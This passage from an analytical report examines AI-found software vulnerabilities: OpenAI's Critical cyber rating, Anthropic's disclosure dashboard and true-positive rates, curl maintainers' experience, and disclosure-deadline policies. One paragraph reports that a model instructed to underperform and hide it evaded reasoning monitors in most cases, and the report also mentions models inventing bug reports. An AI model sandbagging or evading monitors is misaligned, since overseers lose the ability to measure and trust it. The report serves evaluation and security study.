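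OpenAI could reasonably assign the level anyway. Its framework allows a judgement based on all the evidence, and it would be dangerous to wait for a model to break into dozens of critical systems before deciding whether it needed safeguards. On 7 August the company said only that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which is a modest claim and well supported by the evidence. On 1 September it said that Astra meets the threshold, which requires extrapolating from results on a few hardened systems to many. The later statement is probably correct, but outsiders cannot confirm it from what OpenAI has published.

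The 2025 framework makes the judgement harder because it gives no number for "many". OpenAI expected to revise the document before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described a revision as future work. Two weeks later, the company applied the 2025 definition to Astra.

A large number of bugs does not settle the question either. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. These totals are far larger than anything reported for Astra, but they concern one kernel and one browser, so they show how many ways the model can find into the same software.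 OpenAI would need to report how many different systems the model can break into to show that it can attack many of them. It is also unclear from the description how much the researchers guided the model.

### When a search finds nothing

A working exploit proves that a model can produce one at least once under the test conditions, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because the same model may later do more with better tools or instructions. It therefore tries to test models with the strongest available settings and almost no refusals.

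CAISI used GPT-5.3-Codex to search for new bugs in open-source and closed-source software, and the model was still reaching "novel results" after 50 million or more tokens. OpenAI does not say how many of the bugs came that late, but a tester who stopped after a few million tokens could have wrongly concluded that the model would find nothing more. The bugs are weaker evidence of autonomy, because CAISI's experts were involved and OpenAI doesn't describe how closely they directed the model. OpenAI presented the bugs as support for giving defenders access to the model, and did not list them among its reasons for treating it as High.

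FrontierCyber has only seven Elite challenges, and Astra solved none of them. If it had a one-in-four chance of solving each, it would fail all seven about 13% of the time. The result makes it unlikely that Astra can solve such challenges reliably, but occasional success can be enough for an attacker.

A model might also deliberately perform below its real ability. Gooding reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, monitors that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. Astra was following instructions in those tests, so they are not evidence that it held back in the cyber evaluations, but they do mean that OpenAI could not count on noticing if it had. For such cases, the framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

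Repeating a search with a later model also makes for an uneven comparison, because flaws found in the first search may since have been published and fixed. Once a zero-day is published, it is a known bug and may enter the next model's training data. If the tester switches to the latest version of the software, the easier flaws may already be gone. For example, a new model that finds nothing in Firefox after Mozilla has fixed hundreds of bugs could still be more capable than the model that found them.

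## Which of the reported bugs are real?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. Anthropic publishes both numbers on a dashboard, with counts for the stages in between. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model reports, before anyone has checked it. Other organisations also have to sort real bugs from false alarms, but Garrity considers Anthropic the first to do so publicly enough for outsiders to examine (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026).

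### From candidate to patch

The table compares the November figures with those that Anthropic published when it opened the dashboard on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms (share of candidates) | 1,900 (8.3%) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real (share of reviewed) | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review (share of confirmed) | 467 (27.1%) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
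| Reported directly, without review (share of candidates) | 1,129 (4.9%) | 3,225 (8.5%) |
| All reports to maintainers (share of candidates) | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer (share of reports) | 1,451 (90.9%) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched (share of reports) | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Advisories | 88 | 733 |

Six outside security firms review the findings. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic uses "true-positive rate" to mean the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm.

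"Confirmed" findings include duplicates of bugs already reported and "won't fix" bugs, which are real but which the maintainer will probably leave alone, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. Neither kind helps a maintainer much. Anthropic includes them because the firms make their decisions before the maintainer has seen the report. It warns that a firm can also be wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

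Anthropic has not yet reported most of the confirmed findings. It attributes the delay to limited capacity, but some of the 4,147 findings may never be reported because they are duplicates.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers have received did not go through the firms. In May, Anthropic sent unreviewed findings only to maintainers who had asked for them. By November, its description of the process no longer limited direct reports to maintainers who had asked. According to the dashboard, these direct reports may contain false positives, and the 94.2% rate does not cover them.

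The last three rows of the table are easy to misread. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer replied, even if to reject the bug. The patch count is uncertain. In late summer the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

The 733 advisories consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and one bug can have several. For example, three GitHub advisories for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, cover the same three findings. In May, Anthropic counted patched findings with at least one advisory. It now counts every advisory, whether or not a patch exists, so the rise from 88 to 733 exaggerates the progress.

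### Why the 94% rate does not apply to every candidate

The firms have reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic sends them the most severe-looking ones first, so the unreviewed candidates may not be real at the same 94.2% rate. If they were, Anthropic's models would have found about 35,800 bugs in total.

Reviewers strongly favoured candidates that the model had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's May figures, these were 27% of all candidates but about 92% of those reviewed. Reviewers had examined more than a quarter of them and fewer than 1% of the others.

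Subtracting the severe-looking findings from the totals leaves 148 reviewed findings with lower ratings. Reviewers confirmed 139 of them, or 94%, which gives no sign that milder findings are more often false. But Anthropic does not say how it chose those 148 from about 16,800 milder candidates. If it sent reviewers the ones with the most convincing crashes, the rest could be false much more often.

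The November figures are therefore consistent with a wide range of totals. If the firms are right, at least 6,009 candidates are real. If half of the remaining 31,590 are also real, the total is about 21,800.

Any such total would also count some bugs more than once. In the November update, Anthropic lowered its counts of direct reports, total reports and acknowledgements after finding that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of each other. It did not lower the number reported after review, which suggests that the duplicates came mainly from findings the firms had not seen. The unreviewed candidates probably contain more duplicates.

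The true-positive rate has risen since May. The firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed between the two dates. The models may have improved, as the count now includes Claude models other than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also have become better at choosing which findings to send.

Garrity doubted the rate when it stood at 91.4%, because the ledger then listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. Those counts are weak evidence against the rate, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when somebody edits its details and creates a new entry, and a real bug can wait months for a fix. The share of the 3,225 direct reports that maintainers accepted would be a better test, because no firm had filtered those reports first, but Anthropic does not publish how many were accepted.

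### Does the bug reproduce, and is it new?

A single count of "real" bugs combines five separate questions: whether the bug reproduces, whether it is new, whether an attacker can reach it, how severe it is, and whether the maintainer agrees. A finding can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Reproducing a reported bug is the most basic test of whether it is real, and agreement between models is a poor substitute. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper about filtering out models' false findings, describes a supposed "padding oracle" in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A padding oracle is a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions of it and watching how the program reacts. More than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed the finding, including some assigned to argue against it, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

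The 80 agents almost certainly shared a misunderstanding, in which case adding more of them would not have helped. Their opinions would have been strong evidence if they had made their mistakes independently. If each agent then had a 10% chance of noticing the error, all 80 would miss it only about once in 4,600 cases.

A reproducer, or proof of concept, is much better evidence, but someone still has to check it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI's part in open-source bug reports, found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.14% of other reproducers. A reproducer can crash software by using it in a way that no sensible application would, in which case the crash is real but the software may not be at fault.

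A bug may also be reproducible but already known. Garrity found 18 ledger entries for which the maintainer had released a patch before Anthropic reported the bug. He also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, which makes an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, had reported and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. Finding such a bug may still be evidence of the model's skill, but reporting it doesn't help the maintainer. The longer a candidate waits for review, the more likely someone else is to report the bug first.

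### Can an attacker reach it?

The best public evidence on bugs that are real but useless to an attacker comes from curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that Mythos Preview's first scan of the code found a single low-severity security problem.

The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability. It considered another an ordinary bug. It classed the other three as false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered. An application would presumably have been safe if its programmer had followed the documentation.

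The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them. In this scan, at least, the model was better at recognising bugs than at identifying which ones mattered for security.

Five findings are too few to give a reliable rate, and curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, which probably removed most of the easier vulnerabilities.

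Stenberg has since noticed that the reports curl receives often come from models trying strange combinations of its many options until something unexpected happens, although nobody is likely to use those combinations in practice. Other reports describe failures that happen every time, so any programmer who wrote such code would notice at once. He argues that treating these problems as vulnerabilities creates work for maintainers and users without making anyone safer.

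### How severe is it?

Anthropic's dashboard compares the model's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88.0% of the findings, but much less often for those the model had rated critical.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
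| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

Most of the 132 lowered findings dropped only one level, to "high", but 22 fell to "medium" or "low". The model also underrated some findings. Firms raised three from "low" to "critical", so a maintainer who ignored everything the model rated low would occasionally miss something serious.

The table probably makes the model's ratings look more reliable than they are. The firms kept 96% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical in those two categories. In the May results described earlier, reviewers kept only 69% of the real findings in those categories. The models may have improved, but the choice of findings probably explains more of the difference. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic puts the severe ones first. A finding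 that a firm lowers to "medium" may go to the back of the queue and never enter the comparison.

Maintainers disagree with the model more often than the firms do. Garrity reports that, among the findings both Claude and maintainers had rated by late summer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The true gap may be larger. Maintainers usually publish ratings in security advisories, and they have little reason to write one for a bug they don't consider a vulnerability, so the comparison probably leaves out many of the worst disagreements.

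Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers often have their own rules for rating severity, which the model doesn't have access to. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are usually the better guide, but they also have some incentive to play down flaws in their own work.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right in a given case because, as Garrity points out, the ledger gives only the final rating, not the judgements behind it. If it included them, readers could see whether the model tends to make a particular mistake, such as classifying code as reachable by attackers when it isn't.

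### Does the maintainer agree?

On 5 November, three days after the dashboard update, Anthropic sent curl a much larger set of findings. They came from its OSS Scanner, the scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had joined about a week earlier. The email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

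| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

About 91% of the scanner's findings in curl were real if "real" means that they identified a problem worth fixing, but only about 11% were if it means that curl's maintainers accepted a vulnerability. Anthropic's definition of its true-positive rate doesn't make clear which meaning applies. On the dashboard, Anthropic writes that the firms decide whether each finding is "a real bug", but then describes the rate as the share that were real vulnerabilities. The firms' rate of 94.2% is close to the 91% from curl, which suggests, but can't prove, that the dashboard's rate mostly measures whether bugs exist.

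The 11% is not a fair estimate for everything on the dashboard, because the scanner had rated nearly all of these findings low severity, and doubts about whether something is a vulnerability are most common at that level. Curl had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the 45 a year ago. Even so, it classed 80% of them as ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for the vulnerability reports it received earlier in 2026.

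A scanner can still be useful when few of its reports are accepted. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, had already used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a use-after-free. A malicious server could trigger it while curl was uploading a file to that server and, with luck, make curl run the attacker's code.

Such an attack would need an upload of roughly 135 kilobytes and a particular pattern of memory use, which varies between systems. The attacker would also have only about 23 bytes for the code. A crash was much more likely. Curl's team considered the difficulty of the attack as well as what the attacker could gain, and therefore rated the flaw high instead of critical.

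Academic studies have measured lower precision than either Anthropic or curl did. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested specialised detection tools built on language models, and traditional tools, on large, current software projects. It examined up to 300 warnings per tool per project, 6,442 in all, and found high rates of false alarms. The traditional tools often gave many more warnings, most of them false.

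That study appeared in January, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It sampled from all of a tool's warnings instead of favouring the severe ones, so its sample was much better suited to estimating an overall rate. However, the researchers had OpenAI's Codex judge the warnings, so their results depend on that model's ability to tell real vulnerabilities from false ones. Neither the study nor the dashboard gives the most useful figure, the share of a current model's unfiltered findings that maintainers accept.

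Results from even a year ago may be badly out of date. Curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote*. Stenberg says invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, although every recent vulnerability report to curl has involved AI to some extent. He now complains mainly about the number of accurate reports.

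### What makes a report useful

A maintainer needs to find out quickly what is wrong and whether it matters. For Stenberg, a good report starts with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem, followed by the full details. AI-written reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long, even when the bug is simple. It annoys him when reporters leave all the communication to the model.

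Reproducers are a strength of the newer reports. They used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a bug, but Stenberg says a model can now produce a good one after a prompt or two. Tong's report included a complete software environment in which curl's developers could watch the attack happen, and Stenberg praised it highly. A reproducer like that lets the recipient test the claim without trusting the person or model that made it.

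Suggested patches are less dependable. A few from the OSS Scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but in most cases a developer still had to study the long report and write the fix. The finding that curl's maintainers judged completely wrong came with a patch that would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability described in the report.

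## What rules govern the search and the disclosure?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have their own policy for flaws they find in other people's software. All three start from coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainer time to fix it before publishing the details. The finder normally sends a description and a proof of concept to the maintainer's security contact. The maintainer reproduces the problem, then writes and releases a patch, often with an advisory. Users install the update, and the finder publishes a technical account that other programmers can learn from. The policies differ mainly in who decides when the details can be published.

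### The case for a deadline

For more than a decade before they joined Google's Project Zero, its researchers let software vendors decide when to disclose vulnerabilities, according to Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day limit, after which it would publish the details even if there was no fix.

Most vendors have met the limit. Of 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 (3.1%) without a fix. These figures don't show how fast vendors would have been without a deadline. But Project Zero reports that one vendor's responses to flaws in one product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

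A disclosure deadline matters most if attackers have already found the same flaw, because secrecy then protects nobody and they can keep using the flaw until it is patched. If they haven't found it, publishing it before it is fixed could alert them to it. Project Zero responds, in an answer last updated in July 2025, that an attack usually needs more than one flaw, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found a different flaw. This argument is less reassuring now that a model can turn a public report into a working exploit, as Mythos Preview did with an old Linux flaw.

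### Google's shorter deadlines

On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was replacing its "90 + 30" rule. Under the old rule, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, users had 30 days to install the patch before the details came out. According to Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 came out on day 77, and those of one fixed on day 83 came out on day 113. Under the new rule, both come out on day 90, so users get 13 more days to install the first patch and 23 fewer to install the second.

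Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Project Zero has also ended its two-week grace period. If it had never offered one and vendors had worked at the same speed, it would have published about 15% of the flaws in its 2015–2025 figures before a fix, instead of 3%. Some of those vendors would probably have finished sooner without the extra two weeks.

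Project Zero had tried a fixed 90-day period, announced in Willis (2020), before it added the extra month in 2021. Silvanovich argues that the month no longer protects users because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives an example from Anand, the researcher whose online-shop flaw ten other people had already reported. He used a language model to help him build an exploit from patches for React, a widely used web framework, in half an hour. Anand is an experienced security analyst, so his result doesn't show that every attacker could do this, but the most dangerous attackers are also experienced.

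Her other main argument is that several people are now more likely to find the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The total number of reports may also have grown, so this figure doesn't show how likely any one flaw is to have a second finder. The Decoder reports that Hyunwoo Kim arranged with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for just five days. Within hours, people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch.

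Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The gradual schedule partly addresses this concern. Vendors also feared having to fix Project Zero's reports before more severe ones, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* warns that some might stop trying. Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors already put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline. It hoped the problem would shrink as more researchers set deadlines. But if every report has a 30-day limit, an overloaded maintainer can no longer use the deadlines to decide what to fix first.

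### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, dated 6 March 2026, covers open-source software, as well as closed-source software that the company is authorised to test. It sets a 90-day disclosure deadline, which Anthropic may extend by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If nobody replies within 30 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.

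Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. Reports state that AI found the flaw and include a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic also promises not to send a large batch of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a manageable pace.

If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the pacing rule doesn't apply and the target falls to seven days, which can be extended by another seven. Google also allows seven days for flaws under attack. It accepts that this may be too short for a patch, but thinks a vendor can use the time to tell users how to protect themselves, for example by turning off the affected service.

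Garrity noticed that the March policy seems to contradict itself. In it, Anthropic promises to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, but also says it will generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic may mean to publish a short notice first and the full account later. Its May update on Project Glasswing mentions only the 45-day wait for patched flaws. Under that rule, the details of a flaw patched on day 80 would come out around day 125.

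On 16 November, three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened most of these periods for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine, high- and critical-severity flaws will have a 30-day deadline and all others 45 days. Anthropic will involve an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply and publish full details 30 days after a patch. It will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose repair requires changing a technical standard.

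Once Project Zero's limit falls to 30 days, Anthropic's 30-day limit will still be more generous. If a vendor patches a serious flaw on day 29, Project Zero will publish the full details on day 30, whereas Anthropic will wait until about day 59. Anthropic has kept the kind of waiting period that Project Zero considers useless. The wait probably does help protect users from attackers who cannot or do not study patches, but it also leaves defenders with less information.

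The two organisations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Project Zero argues that severity affects the harm a flaw can do, not the chance that attackers will find it. Even if that is correct, a maintainer who has time to fix only one of two flaws should fix the more dangerous one, and Anthropic's deadlines encourage this. Project Zero has less need to set deadlines by severity because it aims to report only serious flaws.

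It is uncertain how strictly Anthropic will apply its new deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings in Anthropic's ledger that had passed 90 days without publication, and another 168 due within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on overdue high- and critical-severity flaws. Project Zero, by comparison, listed ten extensions in 2,103 cases, not counting the grace periods in its old rules.

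The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from the OSS Scanner. Most of the reports Anthropic had sent by November had skipped the outside firms' checks. If Anthropic's own staff didn't review them either, the deadlines would not cover future reports of that kind. This exclusion reasonably spares maintainers the threat of publication over a possible false alarm, but it could also leave a real flaw secret indefinitely.

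The policy also doesn't limit how long Anthropic can wait before reporting a flaw. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Attackers can discover a flaw during this wait just as easily as after the report. A deadline that starts with the report therefore covers only part of the time that users are at risk, though reporting every flaw at once might not produce patches any sooner.

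### How OpenAI's policy compares

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, the maintainer cannot be reached or has not acted diligently, or publication is necessary to protect people. OpenAI may also tell government agencies and other bodies that coordinate responses to security flaws about the vulnerability.

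The table compares the main rules. Google's company-wide policy is separate from Project Zero's, which is stricter about the date.

| | Anthropic | Google | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open source; closed source with authorisation | Other vendors' products | Other vendors' products and open source, including hardware | Open-source and commercial software |
| Deadline | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, plus up to 14 if the vendor has scheduled a patch | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | None |
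| Human review | Generally, before each report | No rule stated | No separate rule; reports must meet the team's quality standards | A security engineer reviews each automated finding |
| Publication | At the deadline if unfixed; full details 45 days after a patch (30 from 2027) | When a fix comes out or at the deadline | At the deadline, fixed or not | Usually with consent |

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends leaving disclosure timelines open-ended. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. That is a fair argument for allowing extensions but a weaker one for setting no date, because Project Zero's researchers had already tried leaving the timing to vendors and found it too slow. An open-ended wait is also harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because the risk that someone else will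 find the same flaw is growing.

When OpenAI finds a flaw, its disclosure team also checks whether the company uses the affected software and alerts the relevant internal teams. This protects OpenAI's systems but may give the company a head start over other users. By contrast, Google's Project Zero normally shares its reports only with its own members and a few Google engineers working with them, even if Google uses the affected product.

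All of these policies are voluntary, and OpenAI's states that it gives nobody any legal rights. The manufacturers that receive vulnerability reports, however, now have legal duties under EU law. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules.

The newsletter also describes Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It aims to give critical open-source projects a shared security team and a common approach to coordinated disclosure. A common approach would help maintainers who now receive reports under different deadlines.

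### Permission to test closed-source software

Open-source licences let anyone read, run and change the code, so a laboratory can test its own copy without asking permission. Closed-source products usually come with a licence that may forbid reverse engineering. A tester who ignores that term risks a claim for breach of contract, even if all the testing happens on the tester's own computer. US copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software. Security researchers rely on an exemption that the government must renew periodically, and the US Copyright Office was taking comments on renewals until 28 September 2026.

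Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, cover unauthorised access. The legal risk is greater for anyone testing a live website or cloud service, because the test runs on somebody else's machines and could expose customers' data. Testing an isolated copy of the software largely avoids this risk, but the restrictions in the software's licence still apply.

Bug bounty rules can give outsiders permission to test, and normally list which products they may test and which methods they may use. The rules can also affect publication. From 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish new reports that earn $10,000 or more and concern its own products, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can remain anonymous and suggest edits before publication.

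Anthropic's researchers followed the vendors' bounty rules when they searched closed-source browsers and operating systems. Anthropic may regard those rules as the authorisation that its policy requires, but the policy doesn't define the term. OpenAI's policy covers commercial software but doesn't mention authorisation. Under that policy, the company generally won't take part in bounty programmes, so it may need permission from another source, such as a direct agreement with the vendor.

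Project Glasswing largely avoids the problem because partners can search software they own. Confidentiality terms initially restricted what partners could tell outsiders. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under normal disclosure practices. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that partners had requested the original restrictions.

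The laboratories have disclosed little about individual closed-source products. Anthropic withheld the details of the flaws it found, and CAISI's work with GPT-5.3-Codex also included closed-source targets. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* is more specific, listing several reports that the team sent to Apple on 30 October 2026, including one about macOS frameworks, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The list doesn't show whether AI helped find the flaws.

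### The hash ledger

Anthropic's public ledger lets readers check some of the company's secret findings later. It contains a hash for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. The hash function, SHA-3-512, turns a document of any length into a string of 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to write a second document with the same hash.

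For each finding, Anthropic creates a record of the project, the location of the flaw, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. The record also includes a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic puts the fields in a fixed order and removes the spaces between them, so that anyone who hashes the same information will get the same result. An attacker might guess the project and the type of flaw, but would also have to guess the exact wording of the whole record to match its hash.

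Before telling the maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic shows only the hash of its record and a commitment date in the ledger. It adds the severity ratings and the discovery date after sending the report, and names the project once the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the record and check that its hash matches the one in the ledger.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a hash in June, another company announces the same flaw in July, and Anthropic releases its record in September. If the record's hash matches the one published in June, anyone who saved the ledger in June can confirm that Anthropic had already written that exact description. Without the hash, Anthropic could have copied the other company's work and claimed to have found the flaw first.

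The proof depends on when the hash became public. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it, so a saved copy of the ledger is better evidence than that date. When Garrity checked the ledger in June, he could not find the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in April, though it now appears on the dashboard. If Anthropic added its hash after June, the hash does not show whether the company knew of the flaw before April.

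A matching hash does not prove that a flaw is real or important, because a mistaken record can be hashed just as well as a correct one. For the CGIF flaw, a matching hash would confirm that Anthropic's record had not changed, but it would not show which of the two models named in its documents found the flaw. Readers would need logs from the search to establish that. To confirm the flaw itself, they would need to run a working test or get the maintainer's verdict.

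The ledger makes it harder to rewrite a severity rating after learning the maintainer's opinion. The sealed record contains the ratings that existed when Anthropic calculated the hash, and the public page shows the security firms' later changes beside those ratings. This could help readers test how well Claude judges severity if Anthropic publishes enough records, including those for findings that turned out to be wrong.

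Someone could abuse such a system by publishing hashes of thousands of guesses and later revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so readers can count the entries it has withdrawn. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash and the date. They cannot tell whether the model made a mistake, somebody had already reported the flaw, or Anthropic corrected the record and gave it a new hash.

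The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, some of them withdrawn or duplicate. More than four-fifths of the candidate findings therefore have no hash that outsiders could check later.

Project Zero uses a simpler method that gives users more information at the start. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. Google's Big Sleep was also to join the trial. Unlike a hash, the notice doesn't commit Project Zero to a particular description of the flaw. It also tells attackers which product to examine. Willis argued that this would not materially help them, since all complex software has flaws. But attackers who can run a model on the named product may now find the hint more useful than it was in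 2025.

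## Can maintainers fix the bugs before attackers find them?

The new disclosure deadlines work only if maintainers can fix a serious flaw in about a month. Curl's developers barely managed it this autumn with the use-after-free that Luna Tong found. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, they received the report on 15 September and confirmed it within hours. They moved the next release up by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. They could have shipped it sooner, but they were afraid that rushing would cause new mistakes, and the extra time let them fix 21 other vulnerabilities in the same release. They planned to warn Linux distributors and paying customers in advance. Everyone else learned the details on release day and still had to install the update.

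### Why finding is cheaper than fixing

Anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies of a model at once, and each finding in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost at most a few hundred dollars. A project can't add maintainers in the same way. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes handling reports to curl in May 2026, when they took up almost all his days. He checked the claim, judged how important it was, wrote a patch, worked out when the bug had entered the code, and then wrote an advisory for users. He also discussed everything with the reporter and the rest of the security team.

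Models can speed up some of these steps, especially reproducing the bug. The decisions are harder to hand over to models, because a patch that breaks something could cause trouble on billions of devices. Maintainers also cannot simply ignore minor flaws. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign one.

Users stay exposed until they install the fix. Attackers could study the Ghostscript and OpenSC fixes that Malcolm found in February, because the fixes were in public code before ordinary users could install them. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws, 629 of the 5,087 it had reported by November, does not show how many users have installed the patches.

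### Curl's bug bounty

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. By the time the programme ended, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of at least $1,100 each. For years, more than 15% of submissions described a real vulnerability. The share fell below 5% in 2025, when many people submitted flaws that a language model had invented.

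These reports took time to disprove because they looked plausible and were often very long. Curl received nine reports in the week before 27 December 2025 and confirmed one. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* complained that some of the others had taken a lot of time, and he thought the longest was 736 lines.

AI tools were finding real flaws in curl during the same period. Two weeks earlier, they had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication, although two of that week's six reports were obvious AI-written nonsense, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Swedish news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have blocked these as well as the nonsense.

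Curl instead stopped paying rewards for reports on 31 January 2026, so that nobody would have a financial reason to make up a flaw. Stenberg rejected charging people to submit reports, because international payments are complicated and a fee would put off some people who had found real problems. Curl also moved its reporting to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, because GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish reports that turned out to be wrong.

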